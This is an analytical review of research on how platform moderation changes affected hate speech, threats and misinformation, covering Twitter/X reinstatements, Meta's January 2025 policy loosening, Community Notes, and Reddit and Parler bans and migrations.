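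A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Stray also reviews, found more antisemitic tweets after the takeover but no change in engagement per tweet. Engagement per tweet should have dropped if the recommender had begun to demote such tweets heavily.

But likes are an imperfect guide to views. Among posts from 2023, Hickey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match. Demotion could weaken the link further, because a post that reaches only its author's followers may get more likes per view than one shown to strangers. The public evidence weakly suggests that views of hateful posts did not fall by a large amount. X could settle the question by publishing daily view counts from before and after the takeover, using a fixed definition. Outsiders would have to pay at least $42,000 a month for a large enough sample of posts, and the European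 Commission has fined X partly for failing to give researchers access.

### What the returning accounts did

Returning users can't have started the rise in hate speech or in engagement with contentious accounts. Hate posts were already increasing before the purchase, and Barrie's data end in November 2022, as the amnesty was beginning. Apart from a few users reinstated early, the people behind both increases were already on Twitter or had just joined. Returning users' contribution in later months is harder to determine because Hickey and colleagues did not record which posters had previously been banned.

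An older study, *I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021), looked at how people behaved after a suspension. It started with 56,927 accounts that Twitter had suspended by 29 June 2019, around India's general election. By October, 1,626 were active again. The researchers compared 688 of these with 870 accounts that had never been suspended, and estimated that the restored accounts posted 54% fewer tweets per day after 29 June, while the others posted slightly more. The emotional tone of their tweets hardly changed.

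The 54% drop is probably an overestimate. Kapoor and colleagues treated everything after 29 June as the period after restoration, but Twitter restored the accounts at unknown dates over the following three months, and they couldn't post until then. The method also measures the drop close to 29 June, when most of the accounts may still have been suspended. Over the second half of the year, the accounts' tweets fell by about 35%. These were also ordinary suspensions, often for spam or by mistake. Users who return after a successful appeal have good reason to be careful, but those whom a new owner publicly welcomes back may not.

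*Evaluating the Effects of Temporary Twitter Suspensions of High-Profile Twitter Users*, a master's dissertation (Desblancs-Patel, 2023), looked at five conservative figures who were suspended during 2022. Musk reinstated two of them, the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Across the group, the first tweets after a return drew more engagement than any others in the sample, but the surge didn't last. Most of the support for later tweets came from new users, which counts against the idea that a ban makes old supporters more devoted. Supporters talked about the banned person much less during the suspension, and their tweets were no more toxic afterwards.

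Peterson gained about 526,000 followers in the month after his return, and Greene gained about 82,000. Dave Rubin, a talk-show host whose suspension lasted only days, lost about 3,000. Five famous people are too few to generalize from. Two of the other suspensions ended in late April 2022, while Musk was bidding for Twitter and conservatives had other reasons to be interested in the site.

Digital Planet's *Here's Proof Hate Speech Is More Viral on Elon Musk's Twitter* noted in late 2022 that Trump, the most famous returning user, had not started using his account again. Even so, Broniatowski and colleagues found that his community's share of vaccine tweets partly recovered after Twitter reinstated him, with an odds ratio of 1.85. Other members of the community must have written those tweets. They may have been reacting to his return, the end of the vaccine rules or the takeover itself, but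 there is no way to tell with less than a month of data.

Other returning accounts reached very large audiences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tracked ten of them for 47 days, including those of the influencer Andrew Tate and the neo-Nazi Andrew Anglin (*Twitter stands to make up to $19m a year from ads*, 2023). Its report *Toxic Twitter* (2023) puts their total at 2.5 billion views, or about 53 million a day. These accounts did gain reach, since they could get no views from new tweets while banned. But the group chose ten notorious people and counted views of everything they posted, harmful or not. Some of those views also replaced views of other accounts, possibly ones with similar opinions. No published study appears to follow a large, representative sample of the reinstated accounts and compare them with similar users who were never banned.

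A study of reinstated accounts would need to cover the replies to their posts as well as the posts themselves. The ADL, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, monitored 65 reinstated accounts and found that they rarely posted openly antisemitic material themselves, but that it appeared in the replies, where other users gathered and responded to one another. The ADL had no comparison group, and the replies to any large political account may look similar. But if these threads did bring such users together, reinstating an account can increase the amount of hate on a platform even when the account's owner follows the rules. A count by author would then attribute the increase to people who had never been banned.

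## Meta's looser rules since January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta relaxed several of its rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in a single announcement, a blog post by its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, titled "More speech, fewer mistakes". Twitter had relaxed its rules over many months under a new owner, while Meta kept the same chief executive. The effects of Meta's changes are hard to separate, even though a single date should make them easier to measure, because the company changed several controls together and Donald Trump returned to the White House thirteen days later. Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that let outsiders see which posts were popular, in August 2024.

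### What the announcement changed

Meta ended its partnerships with fact-checking organizations in the United States. Instead, volunteer users would write notes to appear with misleading posts, as X's users already did.

Until January 2025, Meta's recommender demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false. A classifier helped choose which posts the fact-checkers saw by estimating how likely they were to rate a post false. The estimate was based on whether a Page had often spread false news, whether commenters were expressing disbelief and whether users had flagged the post. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported, citing an internal document and unnamed sources, that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation altogether. The company had taken a first step in August 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional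 committee chairman that it would no longer demote posts awaiting a fact-checker's verdict.

Meta also stopped demoting political content, a practice it had followed in some form since 2021. It rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some dehumanizing statements about immigrants and transgender people. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the new hate speech rules applied worldwide from the start, while the other major changes began in the United States.

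The last change was to automated detection. Meta's systems had been scanning new posts for most kinds of violation, but would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would rely more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence others needed before removing a post, and sometimes required more than one review. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. The actual effect was less drastic, though automatic removals fell by about half.

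### Reactions to news after the demotion ended

The most detailed evidence on reach concerns news outlets, whose posts are mostly not harmful. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news organizations from January 2016 to 13 February 2025. It uses user reactions as a substitute for views, after checking one against the other. For comparison, it includes posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. It also sorts the outlets into low, medium and high quality, using combined ratings from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and fact-checkers.

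Meta announced in February 2021 that it would test showing people less news and political content. It extended the demotion in steps, applied it worldwide by July 2022 and tightened it further in April 2023. The researchers did not assume that these dates mattered. They ran an algorithm that looks for breaks in the level or trend of a series, found 11, and then estimated the reactions to a typical outlet's post in each period between breaks. These are their estimates from 2018 on, without a short period in the middle of 2021:

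| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 – April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 – June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 – February 2025 | 1,193 |

Talaga and colleagues report a fall of about 78%, measured from the highest of these figures to the lowest. The high point includes the 2020 election, and elections reliably raise reactions to news. Measured from the two years before the high point, the fall is about two thirds, which is still very large. Over the same period, outlets did not post less, traffic to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, and reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78%, perhaps partly because those pages replaced news in the feed. The overall pattern is hard to explain without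 the demotion.

Reactions per post rose by 88% between the last two periods, back to about their level in mid-2022 and half their level in 2020. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. However, the evidence that low-quality outlets recovered quickly because Meta lifted a control is much weaker than the evidence for the earlier fall.

The first difficulty is that the algorithm's best estimate for the last break is 9 December 2024, four weeks before Meta's announcement on 7 January. The plausible range runs from 11 November to 12 January, so it includes the announcement, but only near the end. Meta could have begun changing the feed early, or the aftermath of the November election could have raised interest in news. Either way, more than two fifths of the final "after" period came before the announcement.

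The comparison with non-news pages doesn't help much either. Talaga and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the percentage changes for news and non-news pages at each break. News did significantly worse at two breaks, in April 2022 and June 2023, both close to dates when Meta is known to have tightened the demotion. The final rise for news was not significantly larger than the change for non-news pages, but with about nine weeks of data and 21 comparison pages, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers still cite the "sudden spike" in early 2025 as a reason to think that the algorithm also caused the earlier fall, although the estimate of that spike is one of the less secure in the study.

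The gap between high- and low-quality outlets could also have arisen without the new feed favouring low-quality ones. Low-quality outlets had already drawn the most reactions around the 2016 and 2020 elections. All three groups of outlets sank to similar levels while Meta was demoting news, so a recovery led by low-quality outlets may be the old pattern returning once news could spread again. Talaga and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new feed favours these outlets or whether the contentious start of Trump's presidency drove the gains. Their data end 24 days after the inauguration.

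Meta had also stopped demoting misinformation at about the same time. Even if the January changes caused the rise, it isn't clear whether the demotion of political content or of misinformation had been holding the low-quality outlets back. If medium-quality outlets gained as much as low-quality ones, I would lean towards the political demotion, because fact-checkers had less reason to flag medium-quality outlets. That is a guess, and only Meta's ranking data could confirm it.

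### Threats and abuse on lawmakers' posts

The main evidence on abuse comes from *Safety Off*, a report that the CCDH published on 9 June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, covering the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes. An AI system then flagged comments that probably broke Meta's current rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying, according to WIRED's article *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

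Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* gives the headline result, a rise from 24,000 abusive comments to 78,000. But Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the total number of comments rose too, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing one by the other changes the picture a good deal:

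| Type of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Per million comments, before | Per million comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 10,900 | 13,900 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 820 | 1,360 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 3,100 | 5,400 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 7,100 | 7,100 |

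Most of the tripling came from growth in the total number of comments. Bullying grew at exactly the same rate as the total, and threats against Trump, which went from 800 to 1,900, grew slightly less. But violent threats and hateful comments rose as a share of all comments, by about 66% and 71% respectively. If weaker enforcement had a separate effect, it is most likely in those two categories.

Subtracting the growth in comments could hide part of the effect of the January changes. The CCDH's researchers think that comments grew partly because Meta had begun to recommend political posts again. If they're right, the January changes added comments through the recommender as well as any effect they had through weaker removal. It is surprising that comments more than doubled, because the earlier six months included a presidential election campaign, when lawmakers' pages should have been unusually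 busy. Trump's first months in office probably explain some of the growth. Counting comments on the same lawmakers' posts on another platform would help to show how much.

The number of threats matters more than the rate to the people who receive them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who received the most abusive comments of anyone in the sample, has cited threats to her life as one reason for leaving public life.

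Researchers can collect only the comments that are still up, and before January 2025 Meta deleted many abusive comments that would otherwise have been in the sample. The rise could therefore come from people writing more abuse, from Meta leaving more of it up, or from both. Either would count as harm coming back, but only the first would mean that users had changed their behaviour. If the researchers collected comments from both periods at the same time, the older ones had also had longer to be deleted, which would exaggerate the rise.

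Ynet reported that the AI system was about 79% accurate. This probably means that human checkers agreed with about 79% of its flags. It is unlikely to mean that the system sorted 79% of all comments correctly, because it would then have made about 1.6 million errors, far more than the 102,000 comments it flagged. On the first reading, roughly 62,000 of the 78,000 later comments broke the rules, as did 19,000 of the earlier 24,000. The proportional increase is the same unless the system's error rate differed between the two periods.

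*Safety Off* links the rise in abuse to a drop in enforcement, using Meta's own figures. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the changes to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate writes that abuse and enforcement "track one another almost exactly", but two periods are too few to show that. The group also has an interest in this conclusion, since it is running a petition that asks Zuckerberg to restore the old protections.

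The cut in automatic detection is a much more likely cause of the quadrupling of threats than the end of fact-checking, because fact-checkers assessed factual claims and a death threat isn't one. Some later coverage, including Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, connects the rise with the end of fact-checking. That article also reports a newer CCDH analysis, which found that threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X rose fivefold before the November 2026 midterms. X had loosened most of its rules years earlier, so an approaching election can apparently multiply threats without a new policy change.

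The ADL had studied a narrower group in 2025. It counted antisemitic Facebook comments directed at the 30 Jewish members of Congress and found an average of 6.5 a day until 4 February and 29.9 a day afterwards. This is an increase of about 360%, not the 500% that JNS reports. On average, each lawmaker went from receiving one such comment every five days to one a day.

The ADL compared comments before and after a date four weeks after Meta's announcement. On that day Trump, standing beside Israel's prime minister, proposed that the United States take over Gaza, which was bound to set off arguments about Israel. Growth in total comments probably also explains part of the increase. If comments to these lawmakers grew as fast as in the CCDH's sample, the rate of antisemitic comments rose by about 80%, close to the 71% rise for hateful conduct in general. The two studies overlap in subject and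 period, so their agreement only mildly supports either.

### Meta's reply and its own figures

In response to the CCDH, Meta said that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. The company said it couldn't address the study without having seen it. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the study. Meta did not comment on them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. Meta has also rejected the claim that its policy changes led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

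Meta and the CCDH could both be right. Comments on 100 politicians' posts account for a tiny part of the views used to calculate prevalence. Most of the looser enforcement began in the United States, while the figures Meta highlights cover Facebook as a whole. Suppose, hypothetically, that hateful conduct makes up 0.02% of views in every country and that Americans account for a tenth of all views. If the American rate doubles, the overall rate rises to 0.022%, which still rounds to 0.02%.

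A separate problem is that prevalence no longer counts the statements that Meta's hate rules began to allow in January 2025. The CCDH also applied the current rules, so neither side has measured the speech that the new rules were meant to permit, and the rule change doesn't explain their disagreement.

Meta's figures for violent and graphic content are more revealing. Such content became much more common on Facebook, and the company has given a different reason in almost every report. The table draws on Meta's first report of 2025 and on its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

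| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Second of 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
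| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In the first half of 2025, Meta said that relaxing its enforcement had raised views of violent and graphic content. Companies rarely admit to a rebound so plainly. The decline at the end of the year followed a change to the automatic detection that Meta had cut back, so the rise and decline together are better evidence of enforcement's effect than the rise alone.

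The size of the rebound is less certain. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the share roughly tripled, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. But partway through the series, Meta changed how reviewers label its samples, so part of the jump in the third quarter of 2025 may come from the new labeling. In March 2026, Meta said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which could make the latest figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

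Other categories changed less. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Despite its looser rules in other areas, Meta used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement against adult nudity, which then fell on Facebook in the first half of 2026.

Meta justified the changes by saying it had been deleting too many innocent posts. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. By mid-2025 it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, which benefited the people whose posts stayed up.

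But a company that removes half as much content will make about half as many mistakes, even if it is no more accurate. By late 2025, Meta was reporting that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook were correct, so up to one in ten was wrong. That error rate is at the low end of Meta's estimate for December 2024, and not clearly better. This is only a rough comparison because the figures cover different regions.

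Automatic removals fell by 17.8 million between the two six-month periods in the CCDH's report. If 20% of the original 35 million were mistakes, avoiding all of them would account for 7 million of that drop. By this rough calculation, the other 10.8 million or so would be posts and comments that broke the rules in force before January. The new hate rules allow some of these, and mistakes may have been more common in these categories than elsewhere. Even so, better accuracy seems unlikely to explain most of the decline.

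### Banned figures and old penalties

Meta has been reopening old decisions, though it did not announce an amnesty like Musk's. In December 2025 it said it would review banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not punishing people under policies that no longer existed. In March 2026 it narrowed its rules so that it would remove QAnon content only when that content also contained signs of a threat.

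Meta has also made minor penalties easier to clear. Users with a first, less serious violation can have the strike removed by taking a short course on the rules. In three months of early 2025, 80% of the Facebook users who started the course finished it, and the programme removed more than two million strikes across Facebook and Instagram. Nearly half of the users who answered a question about the rule they had broken said they hadn't known about it, which is a good argument for leniency. Meta's summary doesn't include how many users broke the rules again.

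A banned person's content can return through other people's accounts. In April 2026 the ADL reported that clips of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist commentator banned since 2021, were spreading through 105 other accounts. Account bans do little to stop this, because any number of people can post the same clip, and they may have clean records. Stopping the clips requires a system that recognizes the content, and Meta has scaled back that kind of detection for all but the most serious violations.

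However, the ADL's count is weak evidence about the effect of the January changes, because a single count can't show whether there were fewer such accounts before. Fuentes also became much better known between 2021 and 2026. His case is better evidence that banned content can get through while a ban is still in force than that relaxing other rules let more of it through.

### What replaced the fact-checks

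Platformer reported that Meta's misinformation classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%, according to the company's own analyses. If demotion achieved that reduction, ending it would increase an affected hoax's views at least tenfold, and by more if the extra viewers reshared it. However, the 90% figure is the reduction the system could achieve for hoaxes it caught, and there is no public figure for how many it missed.

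In 2020 Meta said that 95% of people who saw a warning label on a post chose not to view the post. Some of them would have scrolled past anyway, so the label itself deterred fewer people than that. Friggeri and colleagues found that links to fact-checks barely slowed the spread of false photos on Facebook in 2013, when Facebook did not also demote the photos. Demotion was probably more important than labels, and Meta has announced no replacement for it.

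Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025, after switching off the demotions. It later extended the notes to short videos and to replies on Threads. Most evidence on how such notes work comes from X, where a note appears only if contributors who have previously disagreed broadly agree that it is helpful. Earlier studies found that a visible note reduces reposting and makes authors more likely to delete the post. But most proposed notes never appear, and those that do often appear late.

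It was less clear whether a note changes what the corrected user posts next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare about 29,000 posts on X that received a visible note with a similar number whose proposed notes never became visible. The study followed the 19,854 users behind these posts for four weeks before and after each correction, collecting nearly 12 million original posts. For posts without a visible note, it set the correction time by assuming that a note would have taken as long to appear as the one on the matched post.

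People whose posts were corrected changed how much they posted by an estimated −0.1% on average after the first correction. The range was −2.7% to +2.6%, which rules out all but small effects. Chuai and colleagues also found no significant change in the number of misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model. Later corrections had no detectable effect either.

The quarter of authors who had been posting the most misleading material responded differently, posting 10.2% more after being corrected. Their misleading posts rose by about 8.3%, though the evidence for this second figure is weaker. Testing many subgroups often produces false positives, but the difference in overall posting remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 characteristics. A second method gave an increase of about two and a half posts a week, or ten over the four weeks. Whether these extra posts cancel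 out the note's effect depends on how widely they spread, and the noted post may have been far more popular than a typical one.

The study covers only original posts, so it can't show whether corrected authors became more careful about what they repost. X also differs from Facebook in its users and in how posts spread. The result is still relevant to Meta's choice, because Chuai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the prospect of professional fact-checking did reduce users' later sharing of misinformation. Meta's old system added penalties for repeat offenders to the embarrassment of a correction, which gave a committed author much more reason to stop than a note without a penalty does.

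In August 2026, 18 lawmakers appealed to Zuckerberg about the loss of election safeguards. Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) argues that this loss could leave voters more exposed to misinformation, particularly now that AI makes deceptive political content easy to spread. The concern is reasonable, and Facebook's withdrawal of its emergency measures in December 2020 is a relevant precedent. But neither Meta nor the lawmakers have published view counts for false posts before and after January 2025, which would test the claim.

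Meta could produce a good estimate by comparing how far the same false claim travelled in the United States and in countries where fact-checkers could still have it demoted. Many hoaxes cross borders, and Meta's fact-checking programme still operated in more than 100 countries in mid-2026. The news agency AFP works for the programme in 26 languages, according to The Star. Meta would need to choose claims that were about equally relevant in both places, which rules out most stories about American politics. The opportunity may not last, because Meta has asked its Oversight Board for advice on expanding Community Notes worldwide.

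## Banned communities that moved: Reddit forums, Parler and Kiwi Farms

Most of the evidence so far covers only one company's site. After Twitter's removals in January 2021, for example, McCabe and colleagues could measure how much misinformation disappeared from Twitter, but not how much turned up elsewhere. Displacement is easier to follow when a whole community moves at once, because members often keep their usernames and tell each other the new address.

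The cases differ in how much the community lost. Reddit closed forums but let members keep their accounts. Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, lost its hosting and went offline for about six weeks. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members target individuals for harassment, lost the services of several companies but still came back.

### Closing a forum without banning its members

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". In the summer of 2015 it banned r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers and existed to mock overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. The worry was that the members would post the same kind of content in other forums.

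In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each one with a user of related, unbanned forums who had a similar account age, votes and number of posts. To measure hate speech, they took the 100 words most distinctive of each banned forum and kept only those that people used mainly as hate speech, which left 18 and 23 words.

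After the bans, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched users. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among those who stayed, the gap in hate-word use between former members and their matched users shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the count from before the bans includes posts in the banned forums themselves, which also supplied the word lists. Someone who used slurs only in r/CoonTown would show a 100% drop even if they posted exactly as before everywhere else. But the researchers also examined the forums where former members at least doubled their posting (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown). Use of the hate words did not change significantly there, either among the arrivals or among the people already present. Much of the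 drop may therefore be the loss of the banned forums' own posts, but that material did not reappear in the forums where former members became more active. Copycats such as r/fatpeoplehate2 lasted only weeks before Reddit banned them or their members stopped posting.

Some of the material reappeared on Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames there, in a community that was still mocking fat people, and concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". However, *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that people who moved to Voat generally posted less there in the six months after Reddit banned the forum than they had on Reddit in the six months before. This was true of heavy and light posters, and of users from a QAnon forum that Reddit banned later.

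### The ban of 2,000 forums in 2020

On 29 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums. Again, it did not ban their members. Two studies examined what those members did next: *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) and *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026). Both found that former members became less hostile elsewhere on Reddit, but their findings differ on whether many left the site.

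| | Cima and colleagues | Di Lizia and Shevchenko |
|---|---|---|
| Members followed | 16,540 regulars of the 15 most popular forums | About 189,000 people who had commented in any of 112 forums |
| Comparison group | Users of three large general forums | Other Reddit users |
| Left Reddit | 15.6%, compared with 2% | No visible difference |
| Hostility in other forums | Toxicity down 4.1% | Slurs down about 20% |

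The studies probably disagree about departures because their groups include different kinds of users. Cima and colleagues' comparison users had written about 1,100 comments each in the seven months before the ban, more than twice as many as the forum members had written outside the banned forums. People who comment that much rarely quit, so the 2% may be too low a baseline. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's group includes everyone who left even one comment in a banned forum. Most of those people lost little when it closed, so the result may understate departures among committed members. The more closely matched comparison from 2015 found 11 and 4 percentage points of extra departures, and a similar range seems plausible for committed members in 2020.

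The two results on hostility are easier to reconcile. Toxicity scores rise with any rudeness, including ordinary swearing, while slurs are much rarer and closer to what Reddit was trying to ban. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that toxicity fell by 6.6%, using medians and no comparison group.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko have stronger evidence that people changed their behaviour. They excluded every comment in the banned forums and compared former members with other people in the same discussions, so neither the loss of the forums nor stricter volunteer moderators can explain the result. The decline took about ten weeks. They suspect that people had been carrying the habits of the banned forums into the rest of Reddit and gradually stopped once those forums were gone. However, their dictionary would miss coded insults, which a community that expects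 moderation has a reason to invent.

They also looked for signs that the communities were regrouping on Reddit. Former members replied to each other more often for about a week, perhaps to discuss the ban, and then their replies returned to the earlier trend. The most committed members commented more in other forums than before, by 5% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). Left-wing members accounted for the increase.

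Average toxicity can fall even when some people become more toxic. Cima and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 5% of the remaining members, where 0.1 is roughly 70% of the average member's score. Some of these changes must be noise, because a few angry comments can move the average of someone who posts rarely. But the pattern held among people who posted steadily, and very large changes were much more common than in the comparison forums. In r/gendercritical, a forum hostile to transgender people, almost 6% of members changed by more than 0.25 in either direction, compared with about 0.2% of the comparison users.

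These angrier users seem to have had limited reach. Only 16% of the remaining members became more toxic and more active, and 21% became more toxic while getting higher vote scores from other users. A platform planning a ban on this scale can still expect a few hundred people in every 10,000 to become noticeably more toxic.

### Two forums that built their own websites

More of a community survives when it has a replacement site ready. The moderators of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, had set up a backup site in 2019 and advertised it to members. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most members from posting in the forum, and they moved to thedonald.win. r/Incels, whose name is short for "involuntary celibates", was known for its hatred of women. Its members had made a similar move in November 2017, when Reddit banned the forum and a leading member created incels.co.

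Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, collected the posts from 120 days on either side of each move. They fitted one trend line before the move and another after it, ignoring the 15 days on each side when activity was erratic. These are the daily levels that the lines imply for the day of the move:

| Per day | r/The_Donald | thedonald.win | r/Incels | incels.co |
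|---|---|---|---|---|
| New usernames | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |
| People posting | 7,600 | 2,800 | 960 | 180 |
| Posts | 26,700 | 12,200 | 4,800 | 2,200 |

After moving off Reddit, r/The_Donald and r/Incels both lost more than half of their posts and an even larger share of the people posting. Posts per person rose because casual members had stayed behind, not because those who moved became more active. The researchers found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who had the same username on both the old and new sites. These people had been unusually heavy posters on Reddit, and they typically posted 43% and 31% less, respectively, after moving.

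The volume on thedonald.win then grew by about 120 posts a day, fast enough to make up the loss in four months, but this growth disappeared when the researchers left out the weeks after George Floyd's death.

The figures for r/Incels exaggerate the ban's effect because they cover only the new website. Another incel forum, r/Braincels, became popular on Reddit after the ban and lasted until October 2019. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 50,000 people contributed to it more than five times. That is several times the roughly 18,000 who had posted in r/Incels during its last four months, though over a longer period. Reddit had quickly removed the small copies of r/fatpeoplehate, but it left r/Braincels up for almost two years, and the incel community grew back on the same platform.

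The tone of the two communities also changed differently after the move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured toxicity in posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. On thedonald.win, the toxic share of these posts rose by 42% relative to its earlier average. It also rose by about a third among people the researchers could match across the two sites, so the increase didn't come only from the angriest people moving. Reddit's rules had presumably kept r/The_Donald's members from writing some of what they wanted to. The incel community showed no significant change.

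### What returned to Reddit, and who left the movement

Many people who follow a forum to a new site keep using the old platform, and they can bring back habits from the new site. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2023), an earlier study by Russo and colleagues, covered about 70,000 users of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/gendercritical. People who joined the new sites while staying on Reddit became more toxic on Reddit than similar people who had not joined. They also became more involved in forums that resembled the banned one, and both effects grew over time.

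This and the fall in slurs after the 2020 ban can both be true, because the fall is an average over everyone who had used the banned forums, and people active on both sites are a minority. The matching can't rule out that those who joined the new sites were already becoming angrier. Even so, the study shows how displaced material can come back without any relaxation of the rules, which a platform would miss if it counted only the members who left.

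A ban might also give people a reason to leave the movement. Russo and colleagues tested this with r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist movements that includes incels. They used 48 unaffected forums with similar users to estimate what would have happened without each ban. After Reddit banned r/Braincels, posting in r/exredpill was 88% higher than expected, and the number of first-time posters rose by 174%. After it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who want to avoid women, posting was 65% higher than expected, and the number of first-time posters rose by 32%.

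But most of those first-time posters had no history in the banned forums. The number with such a history rose by only 46 after the first ban and 21 after the second. For r/Braincels, that is fewer than one in 1,000 of its regular contributors. The true number is higher, because the researchers couldn't count people who only read r/exredpill or who posted there under a new name. The newcomers were apparently sincere. Two of the researchers read 200 of their comments and found that 94% neither supported the manosphere nor attacked the forum. For comparison, posting in r/exredpill rose by about 22% after a self-described incel carried out the 2018 Toronto van attack.

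Quarantines had no clear effect on r/exredpill. A quarantined forum stays open, but Reddit hides it from search results and feeds and shows a warning to anyone who opens it. Russo and colleagues think a ban breaks the ties between members, while a quarantine leaves them together. If they are right, strict demotion of a community is less likely than removal to make its committed members reconsider.

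### Parler's six weeks offline

The shutdown of Parler was a different test from Reddit's bans because Parler was already a refuge, not a mainstream site. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) reports that Parler had fewer than 10,000 posts and comments a week until June 2019, and traces its growth to outside events, including a wave of Saudi users who complained of censorship on Twitter. When Twitter began flagging Trump's posts in 2020, Parler ran a campaign called "Twexit" to attract people angered by the flagging.

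After the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, and the site was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used web activity records from the computers and phones of 112,705 Americans, weighted to represent the country. While Parler was down, other fringe sites such as Gab and Rumble gained users, and total activity on fringe social media rose.

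That total includes people who had never used Parler but may have tried a fringe site because of Twitter's removals that month. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences to compare Parler's users with people who had used other fringe sites but not Parler. Parler's users became more likely to visit other fringe sites on a given day, and their activity on fringe sites as a whole did not fall significantly (summarized in Horta Ribeiro, 2024, *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*).

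The measure is whether someone was active on a given day, so it can't show whether people spent less time on the new sites, found fewer of their friends there or saw milder material. The arrival of Parler's users may also have made Gab and Rumble livelier for people in the comparison group who were already there. That would raise the group's activity and make the shutdown look slightly more effective than it was, so it doesn't weaken the main finding.

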